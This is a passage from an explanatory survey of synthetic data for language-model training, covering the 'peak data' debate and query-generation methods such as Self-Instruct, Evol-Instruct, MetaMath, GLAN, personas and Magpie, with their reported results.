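Sutskever was more cautious in the talk than the slogan suggests. According to a news report that Low (2024) reposted, he also said that existing data could still take AI further. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* describes synthetic data as one of three possible ways forward in the talk, along with agents and more computation when a model answers. He called synthetic data a "big challenge". The comparison with oil is also imperfect, since people can copy data and training on a page doesn't destroy it.

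Opening a paper with this argument became standard after the talk. Qin, Dong and colleagues motivated their 2025 paper, *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, with studies indicating that web data is "rapidly depleting". Yu and Xiong begin their introduction with the "peak data" line. Yu and colleagues' survey is about feedback and training attempts, but it quotes a 2024 article on how AI "is running out of data", which was mainly about conventional training text. A paper may therefore cite the depletion of the web out of convention, so the citation alone is weak evidence of why anyone did the work.

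### The reasons developers give

Recent reports on large models mostly give reasons other than a lack of text for using generated data. K2-Horizon's developers trained four of their models on the same 22 trillion tokens, and say that about 10 trillion of their training tokens are synthetic. They used synthetic text to shift the mix towards chosen subjects and to add material that people rarely write down. Problem-solving with explicit reasoning makes up nearly 17% of the corpus.

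Scarcity may still have played a part, though the developers don't give it as a reason. Their quality classifiers put only 1.9 trillion of 6.75 trillion annotated web tokens in the top two tiers. Reaching 22 trillion tokens with that text alone would have taken almost 12 passes over it, far more than usual.

The web has little text resembling an AI agent's trajectory, which is a record of the steps the agent takes during a task, since few people publish every command they typed while fixing a bug. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Korean company SKT that was pretrained on 8.2 trillion tokens. The developers increased the share of software-engineering data and tool-use trajectories because they wanted the model to carry out long tasks as an agent. *No Second Run* (2026) describes 134 billion tokens of such trajectories as a "first-class data source for pre-training".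 The developers turned more than 84% of the code changes they had collected into tasks that an agent could run, then had other models attempt them.

*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities, gives several reasons for generating data. Web text offers little control over content and contains little explicit reasoning. Site owners block crawlers, and copyright makes it risky to publish a web corpus that other researchers can reuse. The PleIAs researchers built their own corpus, SYNTH, by generating queries, reasoning and answers from 58,698 Wikipedia articles.

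| Work | Reason given for generating data | What models write |
|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues, STaR (2022) | Writing reasoning by hand is "expensive" | Reasoning in responses |
| Wang and colleagues, Self-Instruct (2022) | Human instructions are "limited in quantity, diversity, and creativity" | Queries and responses |
| Wang and colleagues, survey (2024) | "Looming data exhaustion crisis", cost, privacy | All kinds |
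| Qin and colleagues (2025) | Web data is "rapidly depleting" | New data from concepts in web documents |
| Yu and Xiong (2026) | Human text "falls far short of scaling demands" | Rewritten documents |
| *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) | The model's "agentic and long-horizon objectives" | Tool-use and coding trajectories, among others |
| *It's All Training* (2026) | Little control over web content, little reasoning in it, legal risk | Queries and responses |
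| *K2-Horizon* (2026) | Content "scarce or absent in natural data" | Reasoning, programming tasks, rewritten text |

Three of the eight works cite depletion, and none of the three is a report on a large model. Eight works are too few for a reliable count, and a stated motive can differ from the real one. For example, a company that trains on a competitor's outputs has good reason to call the practice something else.

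### Cost, control, copying and the law

The cost of human writers explains the early work on post-training better than the depletion of human-written text does, and that cost appears in both 2022 papers. It is a less convincing explanation for pretraining, because copying human text costs little and generating text takes a great deal of computing time.

Control over content is a strong explanation for why small models are trained on generated data. The main model in *It's All Training* has about 600 million parameters, and by the Chinchilla rule a model that size needs about 12 billion training tokens. The web has thousands of times that much usable text, so a shortage of it can't be why the PleIAs researchers generated their own.

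Two comparison models differed from this one only in pretraining data. One was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents. Even after the two had extra training in answering questions, the model trained on SYNTH led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. Retraining it without the reasoning traces barely changed its multiple-choice accuracy and lowered its open-ended accuracy from 24.3% to 22.0%, so most of the lead must come from other features of the data, perhaps its question-and-answer form. The model did much worse than a similar-sized competitor on tests of broad web knowledge because its training data was built from a limited set of articles.

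Developers can also use generated data to copy a stronger model's abilities. The choice of teacher model mattered a great deal in the MuggleMath experiments, though it would hardly matter if the only aim were more text. Current projects choose their teachers accordingly. K2-Horizon's maths solutions came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and SKT used stronger open models than before to write new data for A.X K2. Copying explains today's response synthesis better than it explains how the field began, because in STaR and Self-Instruct the models learned from their own output.

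Legal risk matters most to people who publish their datasets, because anyone can inspect the data. It probably affects which seed texts people choose more than whether they generate data, since a model can rewrite a copyrighted page as easily as a Wikipedia article.

### How much room human text still has

*We aren't running out of training data*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues that only open training data is running out. Companies with money can still get more. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report from July 2026, says that AI companies are buying old books in bulk, in single orders of between 1,000 and a million, and that booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets. The companies and Beijing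 would have little reason to do this if model-written text were a full substitute for human-written text.

Some researchers think that developers could also get more out of the text they already have. Yu and Xiong open with "peak data" but conclude that human text is "underutilized rather than exhausted". K2-Horizon's developers found that web text becomes more valuable as models grow, whereas maths and instruction data help small models quickly but then add little more. They compared three mixtures of data and used small training runs to predict how each would perform at larger sizes. The best mixture for a model of 1.5 billion parameters was predicted to be the worst at 32 billion, so they chose one with more web text. But the predicted difference between best and worst was only about two points, and they credit new, diverse data, most of it synthetic, with their largest gains.

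Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains already made through better use of the web. They trained small models on every combination of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The data gains came from larger crawls and better filters.

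Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which under the Chinchilla rule calls for only about 6 billion tokens, far less text than the web contains. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from poorer text and do worse when they repeat a small, clean set dozens of times. If so, the largest developers would run short of bulk text first. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can make up for the shortage. They have no particular reason to think it can't, but expect pretraining progress to stall if it doesn't.

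## Writing new queries from seed examples

For post-training, good instructions and hard problems are in shorter supply than plain text. The simplest way to get more of them is to show a model existing examples, called seeds, and ask it for others. Self-Instruct generates more queries of the same kind, Evol-Instruct generates harder versions of each seed, and MetaMath rewords a solved problem or reverses it so that the solver works back from the answer. All three were published in 2022 or 2023, and most later seeded methods build on one of them.

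### Self-Instruct: more of the same kind

Wang and colleagues started Self-Instruct with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote, each with an instruction and one worked example. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier, and lists them in a prompt for GPT-3 to continue with new instructions. The 175 tasks can form about 37 billion groups of six, so prompts rarely repeat, but GPT-3 may still write similar instructions from different prompts.

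Many instructions, such as "Classify this review as positive or negative", can't be followed without an input, so GPT-3 also writes an input and an output for each instruction. When it wrote the input first for classification tasks, its inputs tended to fit one label. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote a correct sentence. Wang and colleagues therefore had it list the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each one.

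A new instruction joins the pool only if it differs enough from every instruction already there. The test is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order:

similarity = 2L / (m + n)

Here m and n are the lengths of the two texts in words, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both, with gaps allowed. The similarity limit is 0.7. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the moon" have seven words each and share six, so their similarity is 12/14, or 0.86, and the filter drops the newer one. "Compose some verses on the ocean" shares only the word "the" with the first, so its similarity is 2/13, or 0.15, and it passes even though it is nearly the same request.

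Other rules drop instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 couldn't process, and examples whose output repeats the input. The remaining instructions go back into the pool, where later prompts can use them.

The run produced 52,445 instructions with an average length of 16 words. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200, of which 92% described a valid task, but only 58% came with a correct output and 54% were correct in every part. When Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs but had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite the outputs, a model trained on the new data did 10% better.

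The number of generated instructions mattered less. The researchers also wrote 252 practical test instructions, on subjects such as email and programming. Human ratings of the model's responses to these almost stopped improving after 16,000 generated instructions, about 30% of the set. On standard research tasks, the gains levelled off after a few hundred.

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-3 could barely follow instructions to begin with and current models start out much better at it. The method remained useful for longer. Stanford's Alpaca project repeated it with a stronger OpenAI model, and Evol-Instruct then used Alpaca's 52,000 examples as its seeds.

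### Evol-Instruct: harder versions of each seed

People write few difficult instructions, perhaps because few annotators are experts and hard questions are tiring to invent. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method for generating them. In each round, a program picks one of six prompts at random for each instruction, and ChatGPT rewrites the instruction using that prompt.

| Operation | What the prompt asks for |
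|---|---|
| Add constraints | One more requirement |
| Deepen | Greater depth and breadth in what the query asks |
| Concretise | Specific concepts in place of general ones |
| Increase reasoning steps | An explicit request for several steps of reasoning |
| Complicate the input | Material to work on, such as a table, code or a web page |
| Broaden | A new, rarer query in the same domain, of similar length and difficulty |

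The first five operations deepen a query. Their prompts ask for a version that is "a bit harder" for systems like ChatGPT and GPT-4 but that people can still understand and answer. Each rewrite may add only 10 to 20 words, so that difficulty rises gradually. A training set full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model worse at ordinary ones.

Take the query "Suggest a dinner for six people." Adding a constraint might give "Suggest a dinner for six people that costs no more than $30 in total, including drinks and dessert." If the next round selects the operation that adds reasoning steps, ChatGPT might add "List each ingredient with its price, and show how the total changes if two guests cancel." The two rewrites added 12 and 16 words, and the answer now requires planning and arithmetic. Broadening would instead replace the original query with something like "Plan meals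 for a lighthouse keeper."

ChatGPT then answers the new query, and the pipeline discards the rewrite in any of four cases:

- ChatGPT, shown both versions, judges that the new one asks for the same thing as the old.
- The answer contains "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, a sign that ChatGPT couldn't handle the query.
- The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words.
- The new query contains words copied from the rewriting prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

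After a failure, the old query goes back into the pool and is rewritten again in the next round. The rules are easy to apply, but they let through any nonsense that ChatGPT answers fluently. Four rounds on 52,000 seeds took 624,000 requests and produced 250,000 instructions. Without any failures, the seeds and four rounds of rewrites would have totaled 260,000, so the rules rejected only about 5% of the rewrites.

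To test the data, the WizardLM researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the examples. They compared the resulting model, WizardLM, with Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 70,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Ten annotators ranked the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on a new set of 218 test instructions and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's own 80 test questions.

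In human evaluations, WizardLM lost to ChatGPT overall, winning 28.0% of comparisons to ChatGPT's 40.8%, but it won 42.9% to 35.0% on the hardest instructions. The latter result is doubtful because the WizardLM team also assembled the test, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred ChatGPT on the hard instructions. The researchers attributed the disagreement partly to people's preference for tidy formatting.

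### MetaMath: rewording and inversion

*MetaMath* avoids the unchecked answers that come with evolved queries by changing solved maths problems only in ways that leave the answer known.

GPT-3.5 rewords a problem and then solves the new version. The new problem and its solution stay in the dataset only if the answer matches the original. GPT-3.5 reached the original answer on 76.3% of reworded problems, compared with 80.7% of the originals. Most rejections therefore came from its mistakes in solving, and rewording probably introduced errors into only about one problem in twenty.

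Inversion asks for a number that the original problem gave, as in the earlier example with the pens. In one of the seed problems, James buys 5 packs of beef weighing 4 pounds each, at $5.50 a pound, and the question is how much he pays. The answer is 5 × 4 × $5.50 = $110. The inverted problem replaces the 5 with x and supplies the total: James buys x four-pound packs at $5.50 a pound and pays $110, so what is x? Each pack costs 4 × $5.50 = $22, which gives

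22x = 110, so x = 5

MetaMath writes inverted questions, which give the original answer and ask for a number x from the original question, in two ways. One turns the original question and its answer into a statement ("He paid $110"), which is hard when the question is complicated. The other keeps the original question's wording, adds the answer and asks for x.

Inversion works only if the result determines the hidden number. If a shop charges $5 to deliver any order of up to 20 items, the delivery charge doesn't reveal how many items someone ordered.

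This produced 395,000 examples from about 15,000 seed problems, half from GSM8K and half from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The examples included 155,000 new solutions to old problems, 130,000 reworded problems and 110,000 inversions. LLaMA-2 7B scored 41.6% on GSM8K after training on the benchmark's original examples alone. It scored 59.6% with new solutions added, 59.7% with rewordings added, and 60.6% with both. Adding inversions as well raised the score to 64.4%.

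Inversions also beat rewordings when the researchers added the same number of each. On top of 80,000 new solutions, another 20,000 examples were worth 0.4 points if they were rewordings and 2.3 or 2.6 points, depending on the phrasing, if they were inversions. (More solutions added only 0.1.) The MetaMath researchers explain this by how far the new examples lie from the old ones:

diversity gain = (1/M) · Σᵢ minⱼ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖²

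Here f turns an example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, the xᵢ are the M new examples, and the xⱼ are the existing ones. Each new example contributes its squared distance from its nearest existing neighbour, so a close copy adds almost nothing. The correlation between diversity gain and accuracy was 0.97, but across only a handful of data types.

### Letting a model improve the rewriting prompt

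Evol-Instruct's prompts are hand-written, and what makes one kind of task harder may not suit another. Asking for a faster algorithm makes sense for a programming task but not for a chat about holidays. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 improve the rewriting prompt itself. Their starting prompt tells a model to list ways of making the instruction harder, plan the changes, carry them out and review the result. They then repeat this cycle, ten times by default:

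1. A model rewrites a sample of ten instructions over several rounds.
2. GPT-4 reads the successive versions and notes what went wrong, such as a rewrite that is no harder than the original.
3. GPT-4 revises the prompt to fix those problems. It does the analysis and revision five times independently, which gives five candidate prompts.
4. Each candidate rewrites the same 50 held-back instructions, and the one with the lowest failure rate becomes the new prompt.

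The failure rate λ is the fraction of the 50 rewrites that failed. A program detects failures from the answers to the rewritten instructions. If an answer begins "Thank you" and ends with a question mark, the rewrite has probably turned a request into a statement. If an answer contains "please provide", the rewrite probably leaves out material it refers to. One failure changes λ by two percentage points, so small differences between candidates may be noise.

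Mistral 7B scored 56.9% on GSM8K after training on the seed examples, 63.2% after training on data produced with the hand-written Evol-Instruct rules, and 70.7% with the optimised prompt. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, the hand-written rules slightly lowered the score, from 6.88 to 6.80, and the optimised prompt raised it to 7.51. In one experiment, the gains rose for 12 optimisation steps and then fell quickly, possibly because the prompt had accumulated unnecessary instructions.

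### Planning a query before writing it

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) modifies Self-Instruct, an early recipe in which the model goes straight from seed examples to a new instruction. In the modified version, the model is given two seeds, analyses what they have in common and what makes them good, and plans a new query of similar difficulty before writing it. For problems with checkable answers, the model also works out the answer while it writes the question. This can be easier than solving the finished problem from scratch, because the model can use the steps it took to build the problem.

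The seeds were 893 hard reasoning questions. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, used them to write 5,000 new questions. The researchers then trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on the new questions by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average accuracy on four tests of competition maths and graduate-level science.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.1% |
| The 893 seeds | 44.6% |
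| Self-Instruct | 42.7% |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoning used for the answers only | 49.5% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, with reasoning used for both | 53.0% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered | 57.2% |

Training on plain Self-Instruct data gave a lower score than training on the much smaller set of seeds. Better answers to the generated questions raised the score by 6.8 points, and planning the questions added 3.5 more. The filter kept a question only if its answer matched the most common answer among several new attempts to solve it. This removed about 40% of the questions and raised the score by another 4.2 points.

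Yu and colleagues also tried the method on open-ended requests, which have no answer to check. With GPT-4-class models as judges, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.9 on average when trained on the new queries, compared with 47.4 when trained on plain Self-Instruct queries and 46.8 when trained on real users' requests. Longer plans worked better than shorter ones.

### Recombining skills

The prompts described so far let the model interpret "harder" and "new". *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2026) controls the two separately. A model extracted 56 algorithmic skills, such as binary search, from a set of competition programming problems, and listed attributes that affect difficulty, such as input size. Each task is a Python program with an input and an output. The student has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from a description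 and examples.

The pipeline first writes one task for each skill. Mutation keeps the skill and increases the attributes that apply to it, so a task about the shortest route between five towns could become one with fifty towns and one-way roads. Crossover combines skills that no existing task combines, and the prompt asks for a program that needs all of them and doesn't just run one algorithm after another. A model then checks that the task uses the intended skill, and another filter keeps tasks that the student solves on some attempts but not all.

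After three rounds, Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode averaged 45.2% on five programming and maths tests. It scored 39.1% before training and 41.2% after training on Evol-Instruct data. Removing mutation lowered the 45.2% average to 43.9%, and removing crossover lowered it to 44.4%. Neither operation alone accounts for most of the four-point lead over Evol-Instruct. Some of that lead may come from the filters or from starting with an even spread of skills.

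Ye and colleagues also report that Evol-Instruct made the model's attempts less varied. They count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right, and by this measure the average score across five tests fell from 55.1% before training to 54.2% after Evol-Instruct. But the whole fall comes from one programming test, where the score dropped from 68.3% to 54.8%. The average on the other four tests rose by about two points, which weakens the evidence that Evol-Instruct makes a model's solutions less varied.

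### How seeded queries go wrong

A model that sees the same seeds repeatedly tends to write near-duplicates, the same few kinds of query in different words. Filters based on shared words miss these. Wang and colleagues checked their instructions for variety by extracting each one's main verb and its object. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered only 14% of the set, which suggests variety. Comparing the underlying skills is a stricter test. Ye and colleagues found that 24.2% of the tasks generated by Evol-Instruct had a unique combination of skills, compared with 32.7% for their own method. Developers can also spot the problem when accuracy stops rising as the dataset grows. Building queries from documents is one way to delay this plateau, because their subjects don't depend on a seed list.

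**Drift.** Each rewrite can move a query further from its seed. Zeng and colleagues used their starting prompt to rewrite 200 GSM8K problems and examined the failures. In one seed, the task was to find the age of a girl's father. In the rewrite, he was X years older than the girl, and X was defined in terms of two other ages, but there was no question. Another seed listed a dog-walker's dogs and prices for each day from Sunday to Friday, but the rewrite kept only a list of dogs and his total earnings.

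Errors can also survive from round to round. A rewritten problem about a restaurant order priced chicken at both $3 and $2 a kilogram, an error that was already in the version the model started from. An instruction to classify "the provided objects" gained seven categories and a list of criteria but lost the objects, which were a dog, a cat and an ant.

Lost inputs are easy to detect because the answering model's response is a request for them. A contradiction is harder to find, since a model will often use one of the prices and give a confident answer. Drift can also begin in the prompt. Two seeds from unrelated fields, such as a story and a piece of code, can produce an unnatural mixture, so Yu and colleagues sorted their open-ended seeds into eight categories and drew both examples from the same category.

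Rewriting a problem can add words without making it harder. One of Zeng and colleagues' seeds asked how many crackers a man ate in a week. The rewrite has him eat them blindfolded while standing on one foot and reciting the alphabet backwards, which doesn't change the calculation. A rewrite can even make a problem easier. In one seed, Marcus will pay up to $130 for shoes and finds a $120 pair at 30% off, so he pays $84 and saves $46 against his limit. The rewritten problem gave the $84 price and stated the saving as $36.43, so it left no question to answer and the saving was wrong.

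Length is a poor measure of a question's difficulty. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write questions about computer science papers and a model with 4 billion parameters answer them. Questions written with CoT-Self-Instruct averaged 723 characters, and the small model scored 68% on them. An agent then revised the questions repeatedly, using the small model's scores as feedback. The final questions were shorter, averaging 619 characters, but the small model's score fell to 46%, while a much larger model's rose from 70% to 77%. The revised questions were about specific steps and numbers in a paper instead of its general message.

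Rewriting can also make queries too difficult. In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran Evol-Instruct for three rounds with Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriting model. By the third round, a judge model rated nearly 70% of the evolved Alpaca instructions "very hard", and the student model's scores for following instructions and writing code dropped, though its maths scores held up. Plotting how often a model solves the queries after each round reveals both faults. If the rate stays flat, the rewrites are only adding words, and if it falls close to zero, the queries are too hard to learn from or no longer make sense.

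Wang and colleagues suspected that Self-Instruct would work best with large models. Zeng and colleagues' results seem consistent with this, since their optimised prompt gave 64.4% on GSM8K when GPT-3.5 rewrote the questions and 70.7% when GPT-4 did. But the rewriting model appears to have written the answers too, so the gain could come from better questions, better answers or both.

Hui and colleagues isolated the effect of the query rewriter by having the same large model write all the answers. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version as the rewriter, using six student models. With the 8B rewriter, the students averaged 36.6% on a strict instruction-following test and 57.0% on GSM8K, compared with 34.2% and 55.2% with the 70B rewriter. According to the researchers, a larger model follows the rewriting prompt more predictably and chooses likelier words, so its queries vary less.

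The small rewriter's advantage is modest and doesn't hold for every student and test, but a large model clearly isn't necessary. Ye and colleagues also got nearly the same average results, between 42.3% and 42.5%, with three different models as task writers, although all three were strong. By 2024, an 8-billion-parameter model could apparently reach the minimum level of skill that Chan and colleagues' experiments pointed to. A generator below that level tends to write problems with missing conditions or no consistent answer, and several attempts at solving them will disagree.

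## Writing new queries from documents, topic lists and the model itself

Rewriting and recombining seed queries produces new queries on similar subjects. Fifteen thousand school maths problems yield more school maths, and many subjects have no good seed set. A developer can instead take the subject of each new query from a web document, from a list of topics or imagined people, or from what a chat model has learned about its users.

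### Questions that people have already published

The simplest way to use documents is to find the questions already in them. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *MAmmoTH2* to build a dataset called WebInstruct. Most of the work went into finding the right pages. They collected 100,000 exam problems from quiz websites and trained a small classifier to find similar pages in Common Crawl. These pages came from roughly 600,000 sites, and GPT-3.5 picked about 50,000 that seemed likely to contain questions. A second classifier, trained on pages from those sites, and a further check by GPT-4 left 18 million documents.

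Another model, Qwen-72B, then extracted question-and-answer pairs from the documents. It was allowed to return nothing, and it found pairs in only 30% of the documents, for a total of about 5 million pairs. Many of the answers gave a result with no explanation, so Qwen-72B and a second model, Mixtral, cleaned up the pairs and added the missing steps, which produced 10 million examples. In most of these, a person wrote the question and the final answer, and a model wrote some of the reasoning between them.

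Training on WebInstruct alone raised Mistral 7B's score from 11.2% to 36.7% on MATH and from 36.2% to 68.4% on GSM8K. Yue and colleagues had removed every page that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or answer, so copied test questions are unlikely to explain much of the gain. Extraction is limited by how few web pages contain usable questions. Even among the pages that two classifiers and two GPT models had selected, 70% had none.

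### Writing a question on a passage

A page can contain good reasoning but no questions to extract. Suppose an engineering site explains that steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so bridges need gaps. From this, a model could write, "A steel bridge is 200 metres long. How much does it lengthen between −10°C and 35°C?" The answer is 200 × 45 × 0.000012, or about 11 centimetres.

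*NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents 2.8 million questions generated from pretraining documents. A model first rated documents from two public collections on qualities such as technical depth and the amount of reasoning. From the high-scoring documents, Llama 3.3 70B wrote questions that readers could understand without the source, and added a reference answer when the document supported one. About 82% of the questions have a reference answer, but most of these answers are at least ten words long, which makes them harder to check than a number.

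Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of questions from three datasets, including WebInstruct and OpenMathInstruct-2. Models had generated OpenMathInstruct-2 from GSM8K and MATH. The table shows accuracy after 2.8 million training examples. GPQA tests graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Training data | MATH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
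| WebInstruct | 14.5% | 26.1% | 37.5% |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 59.3% | 26.5% | 32.0% |
| NaturalReasoning | 55.6% | 30.1% | 46.7% |

Training on questions derived from MATH gave the best results on MATH, while questions from varied documents worked better on everything else. A different model wrote the responses in each dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions. WebInstruct's 14.5% on MATH is also far below the 35.8% that Yue and colleagues reported for a similar 8B model. They trained on all 10 million pairs and gave the model four worked examples at test time, whereas Yuan and colleagues gave it none.

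The evidence on question quality is weaker. Yuan and colleagues report that 98% of their questions were of high quality, compared with 87% for the next best dataset, but the judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that wrote Yuan's questions.

### Human text as the response

Instruction backtranslation keeps human text as the response and has a model write only the query. The name comes from machine translation, where researchers create training pairs by translating human-written sentences from the target language back into the source language. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 3,200 human-written pairs, with the response as input and the query as output. They then used this model to generate a candidate query for each of 502,000 passages of web text, where each passage was the text under a heading.

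Most of the resulting pairs were poor. A passage under the heading "About our company", for example, is rarely a good answer to a user's query. So a second model, trained on the same 3,200 pairs to write responses to queries, rated every candidate on a five-point scale. Training on the best-rated pairs produced a better model, which rated all the candidates again. After two rounds, the top category contained 41,821 pairs, 8% of the total.

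Adding more backtranslated pairs steadily improved the model with this filter, but didn't improve it without the filter. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), a later project that reuses both steps, also describes the filter as critical, especially at larger sizes. With 3,200 human examples and the 41,821 filtered ones, the 65-billion-parameter model won 83.7% of GPT-4-judged comparisons with an earlier OpenAI model. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 human examples, won 71.8%.

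Web pages make poor responses because they have adverts, digressions and the wrong tone. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pages without copying them into the response. In two thirds of its examples, the query contains the page and a model-written request to rewrite all or part of it, which the model then carries out. In the rest, a model guesses the query that the page would answer, writes its own response and revises it using the page. Making 100,000 examples with GPT-4o-mini cost $38.57.

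### Topic lists

A developer can do without documents by listing what there is to know. GLAN, a method from Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch*, imitates a school system. GPT-4 proposed fields of knowledge and skill, including vocational ones such as retailing, and human annotators voted on which to keep. That left 126 disciplines. The remaining steps need no people:

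1. GPT-4 lists the subjects a student of each discipline should learn, which comes to between 100 and 200.
2. It writes a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions of about five key concepts each.
3. A program picks one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts.
4. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 writes a homework question that uses those concepts, and GPT-3.5 answers it.

The number of possible questions comes from the third step. One session with five concepts gives 5 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 31 different selections. Two sessions have ten concepts between them, and the number of ways to choose two to five of the ten is

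45 + 120 + 210 + 252 = 627

Of these, 26 come entirely from the first session and 26 from the second, which leaves 575 that combine the two. (The formula in the GLAN paper subtracts only one of the 26s.) A syllabus of 20 sessions has 190 pairs of sessions, so it allows about 110,000 selections. With 126 disciplines of 150 subjects each, the total is around 2 billion. GLAN's 10 million instruction-response pairs used at most half a percent of them. The number of distinct questions is smaller, though, because many selections would lead to much the same question and some subjects, such as calculus, appear under several disciplines.

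Mistral 7B trained on these pairs scored 80.8% on GSM8K, up from 43.4%, and 32.7% on MATH, up from 10.0%. That is slightly better than the same model trained on MetaMath's data (77.7% and 28.2%), even though MetaMath used both benchmarks' training problems as seeds and GLAN used neither. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge across academic subjects, its score rose only from 62.3% to 62.9%. Training on data generated from a syllabus of every discipline evidently improved the model's problem solving more than its factual knowledge.

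### Personas

A persona is a short description of an imagined person, which a developer adds to the prompt so that the model writes a query that person might ask. A model asked for a maths problem may write about doses if the persona is a nurse, or bouquets if it is a florist. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) assembled Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas, in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. According to *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), which reuses the collection, they obtained personas by showing a model a web text and asking who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. The Decoder's *Tencent researchers unleash an army of AI generated personas for data generation* describes a second method, in which a model creates new personas for people related to existing ones.

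Personas work with almost any prompt, whereas a list of mathematical concepts is useful only for maths. But changing who asks a question often changes its setting without changing the reasoning it requires. A nurse and a florist may both need the same multiplication. When Jiang and colleagues removed personas from their query generation, the average over three instruction-following scores went from 28.4 to 28.3, and the average over four knowledge, maths and coding tests from 52.4 to 52.0. Personas had little to add because the queries already came from varied web pages.

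The public release of Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024) has 200,000 of the personas and comes with a warning that Persona Hub could be used to replicate much of what a strong model can do. It can simulate the questions of a very wide range of users, so anyone could put enough of those questions to the model and collect the answers.

### An empty user turn

Chat software wraps each message in markers, including one that opens the user's turn and another that hands over to the assistant. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 models only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the most likely text after that marker is something a user would type, the models wrote a user's question and stopped. Xu and colleagues then sent the question back as an ordinary user message and got a response.

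The method needs no seeds, documents or prompt-writing, and each repetition gives a different query. In the notation used earlier for expansion, x is drawn from p_T(x) with no instruction or examples, so the queries follow the distribution the teacher has learned. Over half of the queries from the 70B model were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and maths. To change the mix, Xu and colleagues put a standing instruction before the marker, for example that the assistant is a maths tutor.

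The 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 generated 4 million pairs of queries and responses. The 3 million from the smaller model took four graphics processors 1.55 hours for the queries and 50 hours for the responses, so writing queries this way takes very little compute. Llama 3 8B trained on the data beat Meta's post-trained version of the same model on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests.

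Magpie's success is a little odd, because standard fine-tuning never trains a model to produce queries. Xu and colleagues report that the method still gets good queries from models trained this way, and suggest that the models memorise the distribution of instructions anyway. Another possibility is that models learn most of the skill in pretraining, from web pages full of questions, and the marker only indicates which kind of text to write.

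### Training a model to write queries

For harder material, this leftover skill isn't enough. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing LLM Reasoning Capability via Scalable Question Synthesis from Scratch*, applied Magpie's method to a maths model and found the resulting data much weaker than what they got after training the model to write questions. There are good reasons why training to answer is poor preparation for asking. An answering model learns to settle on a correct response to the query in front of it, while a query writer has to spread its output over many different problems, none of them given. A query writer also needs a loss on the query itself:

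loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The next-token rule is the same as before, with the query x in place of the response y. Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on about 15,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH with the solutions removed. They put an end marker after each problem so that the model would learn to stop there instead of solving it.

The researchers worried that the model would simply imitate the problems it was trained on. To test this, they trained one copy on GSM8K alone and another on MATH alone, then compared the difficulty of 10,000 questions from each. The two sets of questions had nearly the same spread of difficulty, and neither matched its training data. The small training set seems to have brought out an ability the model already had.

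The questions were still often too easy or impossible to solve, so the second stage taught the generator to prefer better ones. Another model rewrote 10,000 of its questions, making each either more solvable or more difficult, since asking for both at once worked badly. Each rewritten question x₊ and its original x₋ then form a pair, with the loss

loss = −log σ( k · log [p(x₊) / p₀(x₊)] − k · log [p(x₋) / p₀(x₋)] )

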